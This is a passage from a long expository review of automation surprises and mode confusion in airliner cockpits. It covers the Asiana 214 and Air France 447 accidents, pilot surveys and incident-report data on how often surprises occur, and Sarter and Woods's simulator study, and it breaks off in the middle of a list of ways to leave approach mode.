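The Board concluded that the captain should have gone around. Its best argument is that following the rule would have worked even if nobody understood the altimeter fault, because pressing the go-around button would have increased thrust with plenty of height to spare. The rule is also meant to make crews finish routine tasks early so that they can watch the speed and flight path near the ground, which this crew did not do.

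Dekker, a long-standing critic of explanations based on what people should have noticed, answered that a missed rule does not explain why continuing made sense to the crew. They had seen that they would be too high and had lowered the landing gear early. They had landing clearance, the aircraft was on the glideslope, and idle thrust looked like part of slowing down. He thought the main sign that the approach was not stabilised was an unread checklist, perhaps the weakest reason for a crew to abandon a landing. Research by the Flight Safety Foundation, which the Board also cited, found that crews tend to judge continuously whether they can still land instead of applying the formal criteria.

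Dekker explains persuasively why the crew continued, but he makes the approach sound tidier than it was. The flaps were not yet in the landing position at 1,000 feet. He writes that the crew finished the checklist before 500 feet, but in his own timeline they were still working through the last items after the captain's 500-foot call. They were behind at both heights where the airline expected them to check. The Board's case for a go-around is therefore sound, but it does not show that this crew were unusually careless.

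The controllers had also not followed their written rules. They were supposed to offer pilots a late turn towards the runway and clear them to descend below 2,000 feet, so that the aircraft could still meet the glideslope from below. They did neither for Flight 1951. More than half of the approaches to that runway used a late turn, usually without controllers offering it first, and the air traffic control organisation considered this normal.

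## Accidents in which a protection had switched off unnoticed

The autothrottle on Flight 1951 stopped protecting against low speed when it entered the landing mode that the annunciator showed as RETARD. Two other flights also lost a protection when their crews needed it. Asiana Airlines Flight 214 lost automatic control of its airspeed in 2013, and in 2009 Air France Flight 447 lost the software protection that prevents a pilot from pulling the aircraft into a stall.

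### San Francisco, 2013: a descent mode that started a climb

On 6 July 2013, Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The airport's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to judge their descent mainly by eye. According to AIN's *NTSB Probes Pilot's Use of Autothrottles in Asiana Crash* (2013), the pilot flying was a captain moving from the Airbus A320 who had less than 45 hours in the 777. The instructor in the right-hand seat had 3,200 hours in the 777 but was supervising a trainee for the first time. A relief first officer sat behind them.

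A controller had asked the crew to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and they reached that point well above the normal three-degree path. At 3.5 miles they were at 1,600 feet, roughly 500 feet too high.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) led the investigation. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* and a talk that two of the investigators gave to the Flight Safety Foundation explain what happened next:

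1. The pilot flying set 3,000 feet on the mode control panel, the altitude for an abandoned approach.
2. Less than a minute later, the pilot selected flight level change (FLCH), the 777's counterpart of level change, expecting idle thrust and a faster descent. The pilot had apparently forgotten the 3,000-foot setting. Because the aircraft was below that altitude, the automation began a climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD.
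4. The pilot lowered the nose and descended faster, with the engines still at idle.

Like level change, FLCH relies on the autopilot to hold the speed, but the pilot had now disconnected the autopilot and overridden the autothrottle. In HOLD, the autothrottle's motors release the thrust levers, which stay where the pilot leaves them. No automatic system was holding the speed, but the pilot believed that the autothrottle would resume control after the override. The pilot was wrong about *T*, the rules for mode changes.

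Two features could still have restored the speed. One was the pair of flight director switches. With the autopilot off, turning both switches off would have put the autothrottle into its speed mode, which would have held 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both off on a visual approach and then turning one back on. This crew loosely followed that habit but never had both switches off at the same moment. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this use of the switches.

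The other feature was autothrottle "wake-up", which automatically engages an armed but inactive autothrottle and adds thrust if the speed falls too low. The feature does not work in HOLD mode because the autothrottle is already engaged.

| Height | Event | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 ft | Pilot flying selects FLCH, then overrides the climb | – |
| 500 ft | Aircraft is slightly above the correct path, descending at 1,200 ft/min with idle thrust | 137 kt |
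| About 200 ft | Crew realise that they are low and slow | – |
| 90 ft | Instructor says "speed" and adds go-around thrust | 110 kt |
| Shortly before impact | Aircraft is close to a stall | 103 kt |

At 500 feet, where Asiana required a stable approach, the height and speed looked right. But the speed was falling rapidly through its target, and the aircraft was descending much faster than the 700 feet per minute needed to stay on the path. The tail hit the seawall in front of the runway and broke off. Three of the 307 people aboard died.

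The annunciator highlighted the mode change for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. The pilot flying had not called out FLCH, and the instructor was busy setting the flaps. William Bramble, an investigator, said the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the pilot flying took at least 24.

The pilot flying also got little warning from the controls. As an aircraft slows, the pilot normally has to pull harder to keep the nose up. This pilot had not trimmed the aircraft and was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so a few more pounds were hard to notice.

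The NTSB's statement of probable cause listed four failures by the crew. They mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, did not monitor the speed adequately and went around too late. It also listed five contributing factors:

- The autothrottle and flight director systems were complex, and Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described them inadequately.
- The crew did not communicate about those systems in the standard way.
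- The pilot flying had too little training in visual approaches.
- The instructor supervised inadequately.
- The crew were tired.

### The argument over HOLD

Many people who knew the 777 well shared the pilot's misunderstanding. FlightGlobal reported examples from Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member. The ground instructor who taught the accident pilot had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times and "still didn't understand it". The head of training at a large 777 operator did not think the exception was "widely known at all".

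But more information might not have prevented the accident. Asiana's ground instructor had warned a group of students that included the accident pilot about the exception. Sarter and Woods found in their simulator study that pilots can learn a rule and still not use it when they need it.

Regulators had raised the issue in 2011, while certifying the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle. According to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News about documents from the NTSB's hearing, FAA test pilot Eugene Arnold had been surprised when the 787's autothrottle wake-up function worked in some modes but not others. The European Aviation Safety Agency called this an "inconsistency" and warned that inconsistent automation had often contributed to accidents. According to Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change*, the FAA urged Boeing to make wake-up available in all modes.

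Boeing left the autothrottle unchanged because regulators had already certified it and it had caused no problems in service. The 787 manual warned that in certain modes the autothrottle would not activate automatically, even if the speed was far from its target, and the 777 manual had a shorter note.

Asiana accepted that its crew should have monitored the speed, but blamed the autothrottle's design for misleading them. AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that the airline also argued that the low-speed alert came too late for a crew to recover during an approach. The NTSB shared this concern, explaining in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) that Boeing had designed the alert for cruising flight. An alert for approaches may also need to allow for the aircraft's height and the time its engines take to respond.

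Boeing told investigators that the autothrottle had worked properly and that the pilots were solely to blame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014). Boeing later rejected the NTSB's finding that the automation had contributed to the crash. *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* (Thomas, 2014) quotes the company's statement that the system had been used for more than 55 million safe landings.

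At the hearing, John Cashman, a retired Boeing test pilot, defended HOLD as part of Boeing's wider principle of trying not to include features that override the pilot. Earlier accidents such as Flight 1951 show why that matters. On that flight, the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle after the first officer had pushed them forward, whereas one in HOLD would not have moved them.

But the principle does not explain why wake-up should be unavailable in HOLD. The Asiana pilot pulled the levers back to stop an unwanted climb, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, where it stopped controlling the speed indefinitely. Boeing had already accepted that the autothrottle should add thrust by itself at low speed in other modes. It could have done the same in HOLD, or at least added an audible warning for when the speed became dangerous.

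The NTSB mostly tried to improve what pilots knew and did. The NTSB (2014) asked the FAA to require Boeing to improve its training on the 777's autothrottle modes. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), it asked Asiana to tell pilots to turn off both flight directors on a visual approach if they were not following the flight directors' guidance. The NTSB also called for a special design review of the 777's automatic flight system.

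### Air France 447: losing the airspeed and the stall protection

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) traces the emergency to the probes that measure airspeed.

A pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures the total pressure of the oncoming air. Other sensors measure the static pressure of the air around the aircraft. At low speeds, the airspeed is approximately

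*V* = √(2(*P* − *P*₀)/*ρ*)

where *P* is the total pressure, *P*₀ the static pressure and *ρ* the density of the air. At cruising speed the computers need a more complicated formula, but they use the same two pressures. If ice crystals block the probe, *P* falls towards *P*₀ and the displayed speed drops, although the aircraft has not slowed down. In the BEA's example, an A330 that should show 272 knots would show only 97.

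The A330 has three pitot probes and three separate computers to process their data, so it can normally reject one bad reading when the other two agree. On Flight 447, ice probably blocked more than one probe at about the same time. The autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed from normal law to alternate law.

A control law is the set of rules that converts a pilot's side-stick movements into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. In normal law, the computers keep the wing below its stalling angle even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but in alternate law the same pull can stall the aircraft. Pilots do not usually call a control law a mode, but the change from normal to alternate law was an uncommanded mode change because it altered *E*(*m*, *a*), the effect of an action, just as a change of autopilot mode does.

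The loss of protection was hard to feel because, away from the stall, the aircraft responded to forward and backward stick movements on much the same principle as before. The response to sideways movements did change, and the pilot flying was soon making large, rapid corrections to keep the wings level.

The table counts seconds from the autopilot's disconnection.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Autopilot disconnects; stall warning sounds briefly twice |
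| 11 | Pilot not flying says that they have lost the speeds, then mentions alternate law |
| 31 | Left display shows the correct speed again, 223 knots |
| 46 | Stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 61 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| About 100 | Stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 ft/min |
| About 132 | Pilot flying starts to lower the nose, and the warning later returns |
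| 263 | Aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees in the first seconds. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet. The other pilot asked several times for a descent, and the pilot flying lowered the nose a little. But when the stall warning resumed, the pilot flying pulled up again, with the thrust levers at their highest setting.

The stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. The automatic trim reinforced what the pilot was doing, whereas at Nagoya it had worked against the pilot. By the time the three displays agreed, the original fault had cleared, but the aircraft was already stalling.

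### Bars that returned and a warning that stopped

The flight director bars disappeared when too few of the computers had valid data. Under Airbus's procedures, crews were supposed to switch off the flight directors if they were not following them. This crew left them on, so the bars could reappear on their own once two sources of airspeed data had agreed for about a second.

The automation had been holding a cruising altitude before the emergency, but the bars came back in heading and vertical speed modes. A vertical speed mode that engages by itself takes the current rate of climb or descent as its target, so bars that returned during the climb could have guided a pilot to keep climbing. To anyone who followed them without checking the annunciator, they would have seemed to confirm that the nose-up inputs were right.

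The stall warning was also misleading. It depends on the angle of attack, which the A330 did not display to its pilots. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system treats the angle readings as invalid because the sensors need enough airflow to work properly. This rule prevents false alarms. On Flight 447, however, the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the measured speeds had become invalid, so the warning stopped during a deep stall.

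About half a minute later, the pilot flying pushed the stick forward, which was correct. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the stall warning started again. To a pilot who did not know about the 60-knot rule, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the warning.

The recorders show what the aircraft and its systems did much more clearly than what the pilots believed.

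| Subject | Established | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | The left and standby displays were wrong for a time | Ice was the likely cause; the recorder did not store the speed on the right display, which the pilot flying was using |
| Control law | It changed to alternate law, and one pilot mentioned this | Whether either pilot understood that the aircraft could now stall |
| Flight director | The crew left it on, and its bars could return in new modes | Whether the pilot flying followed the bars |
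| Stall warning | It sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped | Whether the pilots took in the warning, and what they thought it meant |

The BEA concluded that the crew recognized neither the approaching stall nor the stall itself. The crew's actions support that conclusion, but it does not explain what they thought was happening.

The pilots may have feared the aircraft was flying too fast. The BEA explained that pilots' training presents excessive speed as a serious danger, although modern airliners are less vulnerable to it than older ones. This fear would have given them reason to raise the nose and reduce thrust, and the thrust levers were at idle about two minutes into the emergency. However, the crew had used full thrust when the continuous stall warning began, which does not fit this explanation. They may have changed their minds, or never settled on what was happening.

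French courts have disagreed about who was responsible. In April 2023, a court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found that the companies had made some errors, but Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that it found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash.

After an appeal trial in 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court thought earlier action on known risks, including icing and inadequate training, could have prevented the accident. Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty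 of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that Airbus planned to appeal, and Statement's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026) reports that Air France did too.

### How far accident reports can be trusted

Accident investigations provide the clearest evidence that a mismatch between crew and automation can be fatal. They also reveal design rules that pilots seldom encounter on ordinary flights, for example, that a stall warning can stop because the aircraft is flying too slowly. Investigators can use the recorded flight data to work out what would have changed the outcome, as the NTSB did with Asiana's flight director switches.

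But investigators examine few uneventful flights in the same detail. Asiana's ground instructor encountered the autothrottle's exception three times without a crash. An FAA test pilot on the 787 let the speed fall to see what would happen, then added thrust. If investigators study only the flight that crashed, they can't easily tell which circumstances made it different. Flights that land safely also have tired crews, new instructors and broken glideslopes. The BEA partly addressed this problem by studying other A330 and A340 flights that had lost reliable airspeed data while cruising.

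Hindsight can also make criticism of the crew unfair. Anyone who knows how Asiana 214 ended can see that the idle thrust at 500 feet was dangerous, but the Flight Safety Foundation noted that the speed and flight path looked deceptively normal. Some criticism is still fair, because Asiana had set its rule for a stable approach before the flight, and the crew could have followed it without knowing anything about HOLD.

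Evidence of what pilots believed is stronger when they survive. The Air France 447 investigators had only the recordings, but the Asiana pilot told investigators he had been "astonished" that the autothrottle had not maintained the speed. He was recalling this after a crash and had an obvious interest in the findings, but his account fits his actions and the similar gaps that investigators found in other Asiana pilots' knowledge.

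The Asiana pilot said that Korean culture made it very hard for a junior pilot to decide to go around. The NTSB's investigators considered other explanations for the delay in going around, including surprise and unclear company rules, which may have led each captain to think the decision was the other's. All of these explanations could be true, and the interviews are not enough to determine how much each factor mattered.

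Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about the cause. Sumwalt did not think that Asiana 214 was "a case of crew competency", while the NTSB's slides described the pilot flying as experienced but lacking critical flying skills. Boeing and the NTSB agreed that the autothrottle had worked as designed, but disagreed about whether the design had contributed. The crew could have prevented the crash by watching the speed, but an autothrottle that activated automatically in HOLD could also have prevented it. Flight data cannot determine whether the crew's failure to watch the speed or the autothrottle's design should be called the probable cause.

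Five of the six events in the BEA's summary of the Air France 447 accident concern what the crew did or failed to do, whereas the appeal court held the companies entirely responsible. The BEA was trying to improve safety and explicitly did not assign blame, while the court had to decide on criminal liability. The verdict is therefore weak evidence against the BEA's account of what happened in the cockpit.

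Accident reports also cannot show how often pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing. Boeing's figure of 55 million safe landings does not give that rate either, because nobody counted how many of those crews expected an autothrottle in HOLD to control their speed. Estimating the rate requires evidence from flights that ended safely, including those on which a pilot noticed the problem in time.

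## Surveys and incident reports on how often surprises happen

In 1986 and 1987, Wiener asked volunteer Boeing 757 pilots how strongly they agreed with statements about the aircraft's automation. According to Sarter and Woods, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that things still happened that surprised them, but only about 20% agreed that the flight management system had modes and features they did not understand. So at least a third of these pilots were still surprised but did not report a gap in their knowledge.

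Ratings like these suggest that surprises are widespread, but they don't show what happened or how often. To find out, researchers have asked pilots to describe or count particular events, collected incident reports and watched crews on ordinary flights.

### What surprised one airline's 737 pilots

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. The respondents averaged 944 hours on the aircraft, so on the whole they were not beginners. Their ratings of Wiener's two statements broadly matched those of the 757 pilots. They also described events that surprised them and features they found unclear. Sarter and Woods sorted these reports by theme, leaving out any problem that only one pilot mentioned. The table gives the main themes.

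| Theme | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 54 | The computer rejects a new altitude limit during an approach |
| How VNAV calculates and follows a path | 38 | The aircraft does not start its programmed descent |
| Uncommanded mode changes | 28 | Vertical speed mode reverts to level change |
| Rarely used features | 14 | A function for arriving at a required time |
| Hidden or competing targets | 10 | The dialled altitude overrides the programmed descent |
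| Several methods for one task | 10 | The pilot is unsure which one to use |
| Data not carried between pages | 9 | The aircraft speeds up when it starts down |
| Partial failures | 3 | The pilot cannot tell which functions still work |

Vertical navigation was the largest group overall because pilots also reported trouble with returning to VNAV after a controller's instruction, with one of its descent modes and with cancelling the approach mode. The data-entry figure is partly due to this airline's use of three slightly different versions of the software. An entry formatted correctly for one version could produce an "Invalid Entry" message in another.

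One of the VNAV reports describes the missed descent mentioned near the beginning. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not update their cruise altitude. At the point where the descent should have begun, the autopilot, autothrottle and VNAV were all on, yet the aircraft stayed level. While the crew worked out why, the speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the system put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its programmed path. The speed rose to the maximum limit, and the steep descent set off an alert at air traffic control.

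The aircraft also flies past the descent point and slows down if the pilot forgets to dial a lower altitude into the mode control panel, because VNAV will not descend below the altitude set there. A crew who see only that the aircraft is still level can't tell whether the stored cruise altitude or the dialled altitude is the cause.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 during 15 simulator sessions. By the later sessions, the crews were having the same kinds of trouble the airline's pilots had described. These observations support the list of problems because they don't depend on who chose to answer a questionnaire, but they can't confirm how common each problem is in service.

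### A larger survey in Asia and the Pacific

Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation (BASI) later surveyed pilots of many aircraft types for its *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998). Airlines in the Asia-Pacific region distributed 5,023 forms, and pilots returned 1,268 of them (25%). About half the respondents were Australian, and more than 80% flew Boeing aircraft.

| Statement, in shortened form | Agreed |
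|---|---|
| I have selected the wrong mode by mistake | 73% |
| Some things about the automation still take me by surprise | 61% |
| Modes can change without adequate indication | 31% |
| I worry that the automation may be doing something I don't know about | 21% |
| There are some modes I still don't understand | 15% |
| The system sometimes fails to capture an altitude as I expect | 15% |
| There are too many modes | 9% |

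Only about 11% said they did not always know which mode the automation was in. A pilot can know the mode and still be wrong about the rules or the data, which is why this figure can be consistent with the 61% who still met surprises. The 73% figure covers a whole career and includes slips that a pilot corrected at once, so it is a poor measure of how often mode errors happen.

BASI also asked pilots for specific events in which they had trouble selecting or keeping track of a mode, and 338 gave a usable answer. Of these events, 44% happened during descent, 18% during precision approaches and 16% during go-arounds. In 28% of the events, pilots did not know enough about how a mode behaved, and in 21% the difficulty was a mode change that was unnoticed, poorly displayed or uncommanded.

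Airbus pilots reported surprises more often than Boeing pilots. 68% of Airbus captains and 55% of Boeing captains agreed with the statement about surprises. BASI warned that the Boeing pilots had more experience on their aircraft, an average of 2,379 hours compared with 1,789 for the Airbus pilots, which may account for some of the difference.

### Two or three a year

An attitude survey can't show how often surprises happen, because a pilot who had one in the past year and a pilot who had ten may both tick "agree". For *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, a sample they describe as representative, and found an average of about three automation surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, the industry's term for a position, speed or configuration that reduces the margin of safety. If those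 cases are typical, surprises would put the average pilot in such a state less than once every three years.

*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* adapted the Dutch questions to a narrower subject. Mode confusion there means that a crew believe the automation is in a different mode from the actual one, or do not understand how it behaves in a mode. In June 2021, 145 pilots answered an online questionnaire, and 81% of them flew the Boeing 737. The invitation went out through an airline crew association, social networks and message groups, so the response rate cannot be calculated.

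The pilots reported an average of 2.01 mode confusions in their last year of flying, with a 95% margin of error of 0.40. A third reported none, 52% reported one to three, 12% reported four to six, and five pilots chose a higher range. The average matches the result of using the midpoint of each range and counting "more than 20" as 20. By that calculation, the two pilots with the highest answers account for about a ninth of all the events, and the average without them is 1.8. One of the two had also said that they rarely experienced mode confusion.

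The answers are more uneven than chance would produce. If mode confusions happened at random to all pilots at the same average rate, the share who had none in a year would be

*e*^(−2.01) ≈ 13%

The actual share was 33%. Some pilots may get confused much more often than others, and those with fewer flying hours reported more events. Pilots may also differ in what they count. Some may include every brief confusion about the annunciator, while others include only events that disturbed the flight.

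Most of the consequences were minor. Forty pilots reported having to correct the aircraft's vertical path, and 12 reported an unstable approach followed by a go-around. One reported an accident but gave no details. The pilot noticed the confusion in 81% of cases, a colleague noticed it in 17%, and an alert revealed it in only 1%.

The article suggests that Boeing aircraft may be more prone to mode confusion, the reverse of BASI's result for surprises. But only 12 respondents flew Airbus aircraft and only seven flew Embraers, and the article describes its comparison of yearly rates as inconclusive. Neither survey is good evidence that one manufacturer's automation is more confusing than another's.

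### What pilots report after an incident

In the United States, pilots can send voluntary reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Rosenkrans quotes several reports from 2007. In one, the first officer of a DC-9 cruising at 34,000 feet was cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot from altitude hold into climb mode. Light turbulence hid the slow climb until an alert sounded, and the aircraft strayed about 300 feet from its assigned altitude.

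In another report, a 737 flew through the wake of an aircraft ahead while turning to a new heading. The roll mode changed from heading select to control wheel steering, in which the aircraft follows the pilot's wheel movements instead of the dialled heading. Neither pilot noticed the change, and they were about 70 degrees off course when a controller intervened.

Nobody was hurt in these two cases, and an accident investigator would never have examined them. The reports are valuable because the pilots could explain what they intended and what they missed.

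Incident reports, like the surveys, show that pilots have the most trouble with vertical navigation. Aviation Week's *Incidents Reveal Mode Confusion* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysis of 184 mode-awareness incidents, of which 74% involved vertical navigation and 26% horizontal navigation. The *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* puts the vertical share of what appears to be the same set at 62.7%, possibly because it describes a separate category for incidents that involved both directions. In the surveys, the 737 pilots who wrote to Sarter and Woods had the most trouble with vertical navigation, and 89% of the Brazilian respondents thought the modes for vertical path and speed were the most confusing.

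None of these percentages is a rate per flight. A database of voluntary reports leaves out flights without incidents and incidents that crews did not report. Sarter and Woods noted that analyses of ASRS reports covered only incidents serious enough to threaten safety. Controllers had contacted both crews in the examples above, whereas the Brazilian pilots credited controllers with almost none of their discoveries. Crews may be more likely to file a report when someone outside the cockpit has also noticed the mistake.

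### The FAA's four sets of evidence

The broadest collection of data is in the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). An FAA advisory committee and an aviation safety team set up the working group, which brought together regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, including Sarter and Woods. The report combined four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Number | Selection |
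|---|---|---|
| Accident reports | 26 | Accidents worldwide since the FAA's 1996 study of cockpit automation, with final reports by July 2009 |
| Major incident reports | 20 | Same period; formal investigations of events short of an accident |
| ASRS reports | 734 | US reports from 2001 to 2007, found by keyword and then judged relevant |
| Observed flights | 9,155 | Normal flights worldwide, with a trained observer present |

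Because of the dates, none of the 26 accidents are among those in the preceding sections, so they are a separate check on the same problem. Mode selection errors were a factor in seven of them (27%). In roughly a quarter, pilots had too much confidence in the automation. More than half involved reduced situation awareness, and more than half involved pilots who were "out of the control loop", meaning too detached from the flying to take over when necessary.

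The group chose these accidents because they involved systems for managing the flight path, so the shares among all airline accidents would be lower if the others seldom involved such errors. The mode selection figure is easier to interpret than the situation awareness figure, because flight data may confirm a wrong selection, while Flach's warning about circular reasoning applies to lost awareness.

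The observed flights come closest to a sample of ordinary flying. Trained observers sat in the cockpit, recorded threats and errors, and rated the crew's performance. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group analysed their written accounts and found that pilots' use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings for using automation, both during take-off and climb and during descent, approach and landing. That percentage is a share of the poor or marginal ratings, not of all flights.

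Some crews announced and cross-checked modes correctly and still became confused. Others avoided confusion by anticipating what a selection would do, and they briefed each other in more detail than their procedures required. An observer can see much of this but will miss a pilot who is puzzled for five seconds and says nothing. Crews may also fly more carefully when someone is watching.

The observers also noted aircraft malfunctions as a threat on 20% of normal flights. This makes it more plausible that the Dutch pilots were right to report malfunctions, which *Models of Automation Surprise* reinterpreted as misunderstandings. It doesn't prove they were right, because the 20% covers faults of any kind in any part of the aircraft.

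The working group also cites a 2011 Boeing survey of airline pilots worldwide. In the survey, 61% reported repeated difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system during their first six months on their current aircraft, and only 25% said they had been adequately prepared. Difficulty is a broader category than surprise, since a pilot may know what the system is doing and still struggle to make it do something else.

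### How the figures fit together

The Dutch and Brazilian rates are compatible. An automation surprise can come from a fault, an odd calculation or a forgotten entry, and mode confusion covers only some of these, so two mode confusions a year would fit well with three surprises. But the samples are too different to conclude that two-thirds of surprises are mode confusions.

A rate that seems low to one pilot can still mean many events for an airline. Suppose a short-haul pilot flies 400 flights a year and has three automation surprises, fewer than one per hundred flights. An airline with 1,000 such pilots would have 3,000 reports a year if every pilot recorded each surprise. If both pilots on a flight always shared the surprise, those reports would describe 1,500 separate events. Even if only 5% of those events led to an undesired aircraft state, the airline would have 75 such cases a year.

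The reliability of the surveys depends partly on who answered. In BASI's survey, 61% of the 1,268 respondents, or about 770 pilots, said they still met surprises. Among all 5,023 pilots sent the form, the figure would be about 15% if every non-respondent would have disagreed and about 90% if they would all have agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but the response rate alone can't rule out either. Pilots who have a surprise to report may be more likely to reply, which would raise the figure, while those who fear criticism may not reply.

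A large sample doesn't correct for differences between pilots who take part in a survey and pilots who don't. In AeroSafety World (2010), Hemant Bhana reported a survey of 273 pilots, about 4.5% of those at one US airline, with a margin of error of 5.8%. That margin accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, as does the margin of 0.40 in the Brazilian survey.

About 76% of the pilots in Bhana's survey said they deliberately monitored the mode during at least 86% of manoeuvres such as starting a descent or levelling off. Yet Boeing research cited by Rosenkrans found that pilots miss 30 to 40% of the mode changes that the annunciator highlights with a box. Pilots can look without noticing, but the contrast suggests that they overrate their own monitoring. Only 20% of Bhana's pilots said they checked the mode that often after an interruption such as a cabin problem or a toilet break.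 The crew near Renmark were caught out by this kind of failure to check.

Memory can distort a yearly count in either direction. Pilots may forget a brief surprise that had no consequences, or include one that happened 18 months ago. They also can't count a mismatch they never noticed.

The main distortion in incident reports is underreporting. BASI gave three reasons for it: incidents involving human error tend to go unreported, pilots fear the consequences of reporting them, and pilots may see their errors as too minor to matter. Pilots had also not reported most of the false height readings on Flight 1951's aircraft.

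Most pilots of automated aircraft therefore seem to encounter surprises, probably a few times a year, and most of these events seem to do no harm. Surveys from several countries over three decades support the conclusion that most pilots encounter them, although the newest dates from 2021. The yearly rate is less certain because it rests mainly on two surveys, and the evidence on harm comes largely from pilots' own accounts of events they survived.

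A harmless surprise can expose the same fault as a fatal one. Whether a pilot corrects the altitude in time may depend on the weather, the height or a colleague's glance at the right display, none of which changes the rule that caused the surprise. Crews near Moscow and Helsinki recovered from the same hazard that later destroyed the aircraft at Nagoya. But the number of such events is not a simple predictor of accidents. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group described the relationship between incidents and accidents as complex, and warned that reducing one risk can create others. The ten 737 pilots who had lost track of the active target could tell a manufacturer which two altitude settings crews were mixing up, though not how likely a crash was.

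## Simulator and eye-tracking experiments

In a simulator, researchers can create the kind of mismatch that surveys and incident reports miss and see whether the pilot notices. They can also ask the pilot what the automation will do next and record where the pilot is looking.

Sarter and Woods used the complaints from their 737 survey to design a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time. Fourteen of them already flew the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft and had no hours in such cockpits. An instructor played both the second pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer sat behind them, set off failures and noted what the pilot did.

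The flight contained a series of events or questions, called probes, that each tested one thing. During a climb, for example, the instructor pulled on the control column, which changed the pitch mode, and the pilot had to say whether the aircraft would still level off at the selected altitude. Sarter and Woods asked their questions in quiet parts of the flight and told the pilots not to hurry.

Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but more than 14 had trouble with each of seven less familiar tasks and questions.

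### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

At the start of a takeoff in this aircraft, the pilot moves the thrust levers partway forward and presses a button to start the autothrottle's takeoff mode. The annunciator shows N1, and the autothrottle pushes the levers to takeoff thrust. At 64 knots the display changes to THR HOLD (throttle hold). The levers then stay in place, but the pilot can move them freely.

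If the pilot pulls the levers back above 64 knots, they therefore stay at idle, but below that speed the autothrottle pushes them forward again towards takeoff thrust unless the pilot disconnects it. In the notation used earlier, the action *a* is the same in both cases, but *m* is different, and so is the effect *E*(*m*, *a*).

Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots, and stressed the speed. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling the thrust levers back, reversing the thrust and braking, which would have left the autothrottle connected. Sarter and Woods then asked the pilots directly whether they would also disconnect it.

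| Answer | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Disconnected the autothrottle and explained why | 3 |
| Disconnected it, but only because they thought it was standard procedure | 1 |
| Left it connected, then recognised the omission when asked | 3 |
| Left it connected, was unsure when asked, and would hold the levers back by hand | 2 |
| Left it connected and did not correct the answer when asked | 11 |

The pilots were describing a procedure, so the result shows how many had the wrong plan, not how many would have failed to stop. A pilot with a hand on the levers would probably feel them move forward, and the two who proposed to hold them back made a similar point after the flight. But Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to hold them. Even a pilot who reacted quickly would have to work out, while braking, why the engines were speeding up.

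### Predicting a mode and getting out of one

Sarter and Woods also asked the 20 pilots what the annunciator would show during the takeoff roll. Five named both N1 and THR HOLD, 12 named one of them, and three named neither. Only one pilot could predict the whole sequence.

The pilots did a little better on questions about descents. Nine knew how the automation holds speed in one of the two VNAV descent modes, and eight knew this for the other. Without this knowledge, a pilot can't tell whether a thrust lever that stays still is a sign of trouble.

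Another probe came late in the approach, with the autopilot following the radio beams to the runway in approach mode. The pilots had to say how they would leave this mode if a controller told them to turn and change altitude to avoid another aircraft. Three methods would have worked:

- pressing the go-around buttons on the thrust levers
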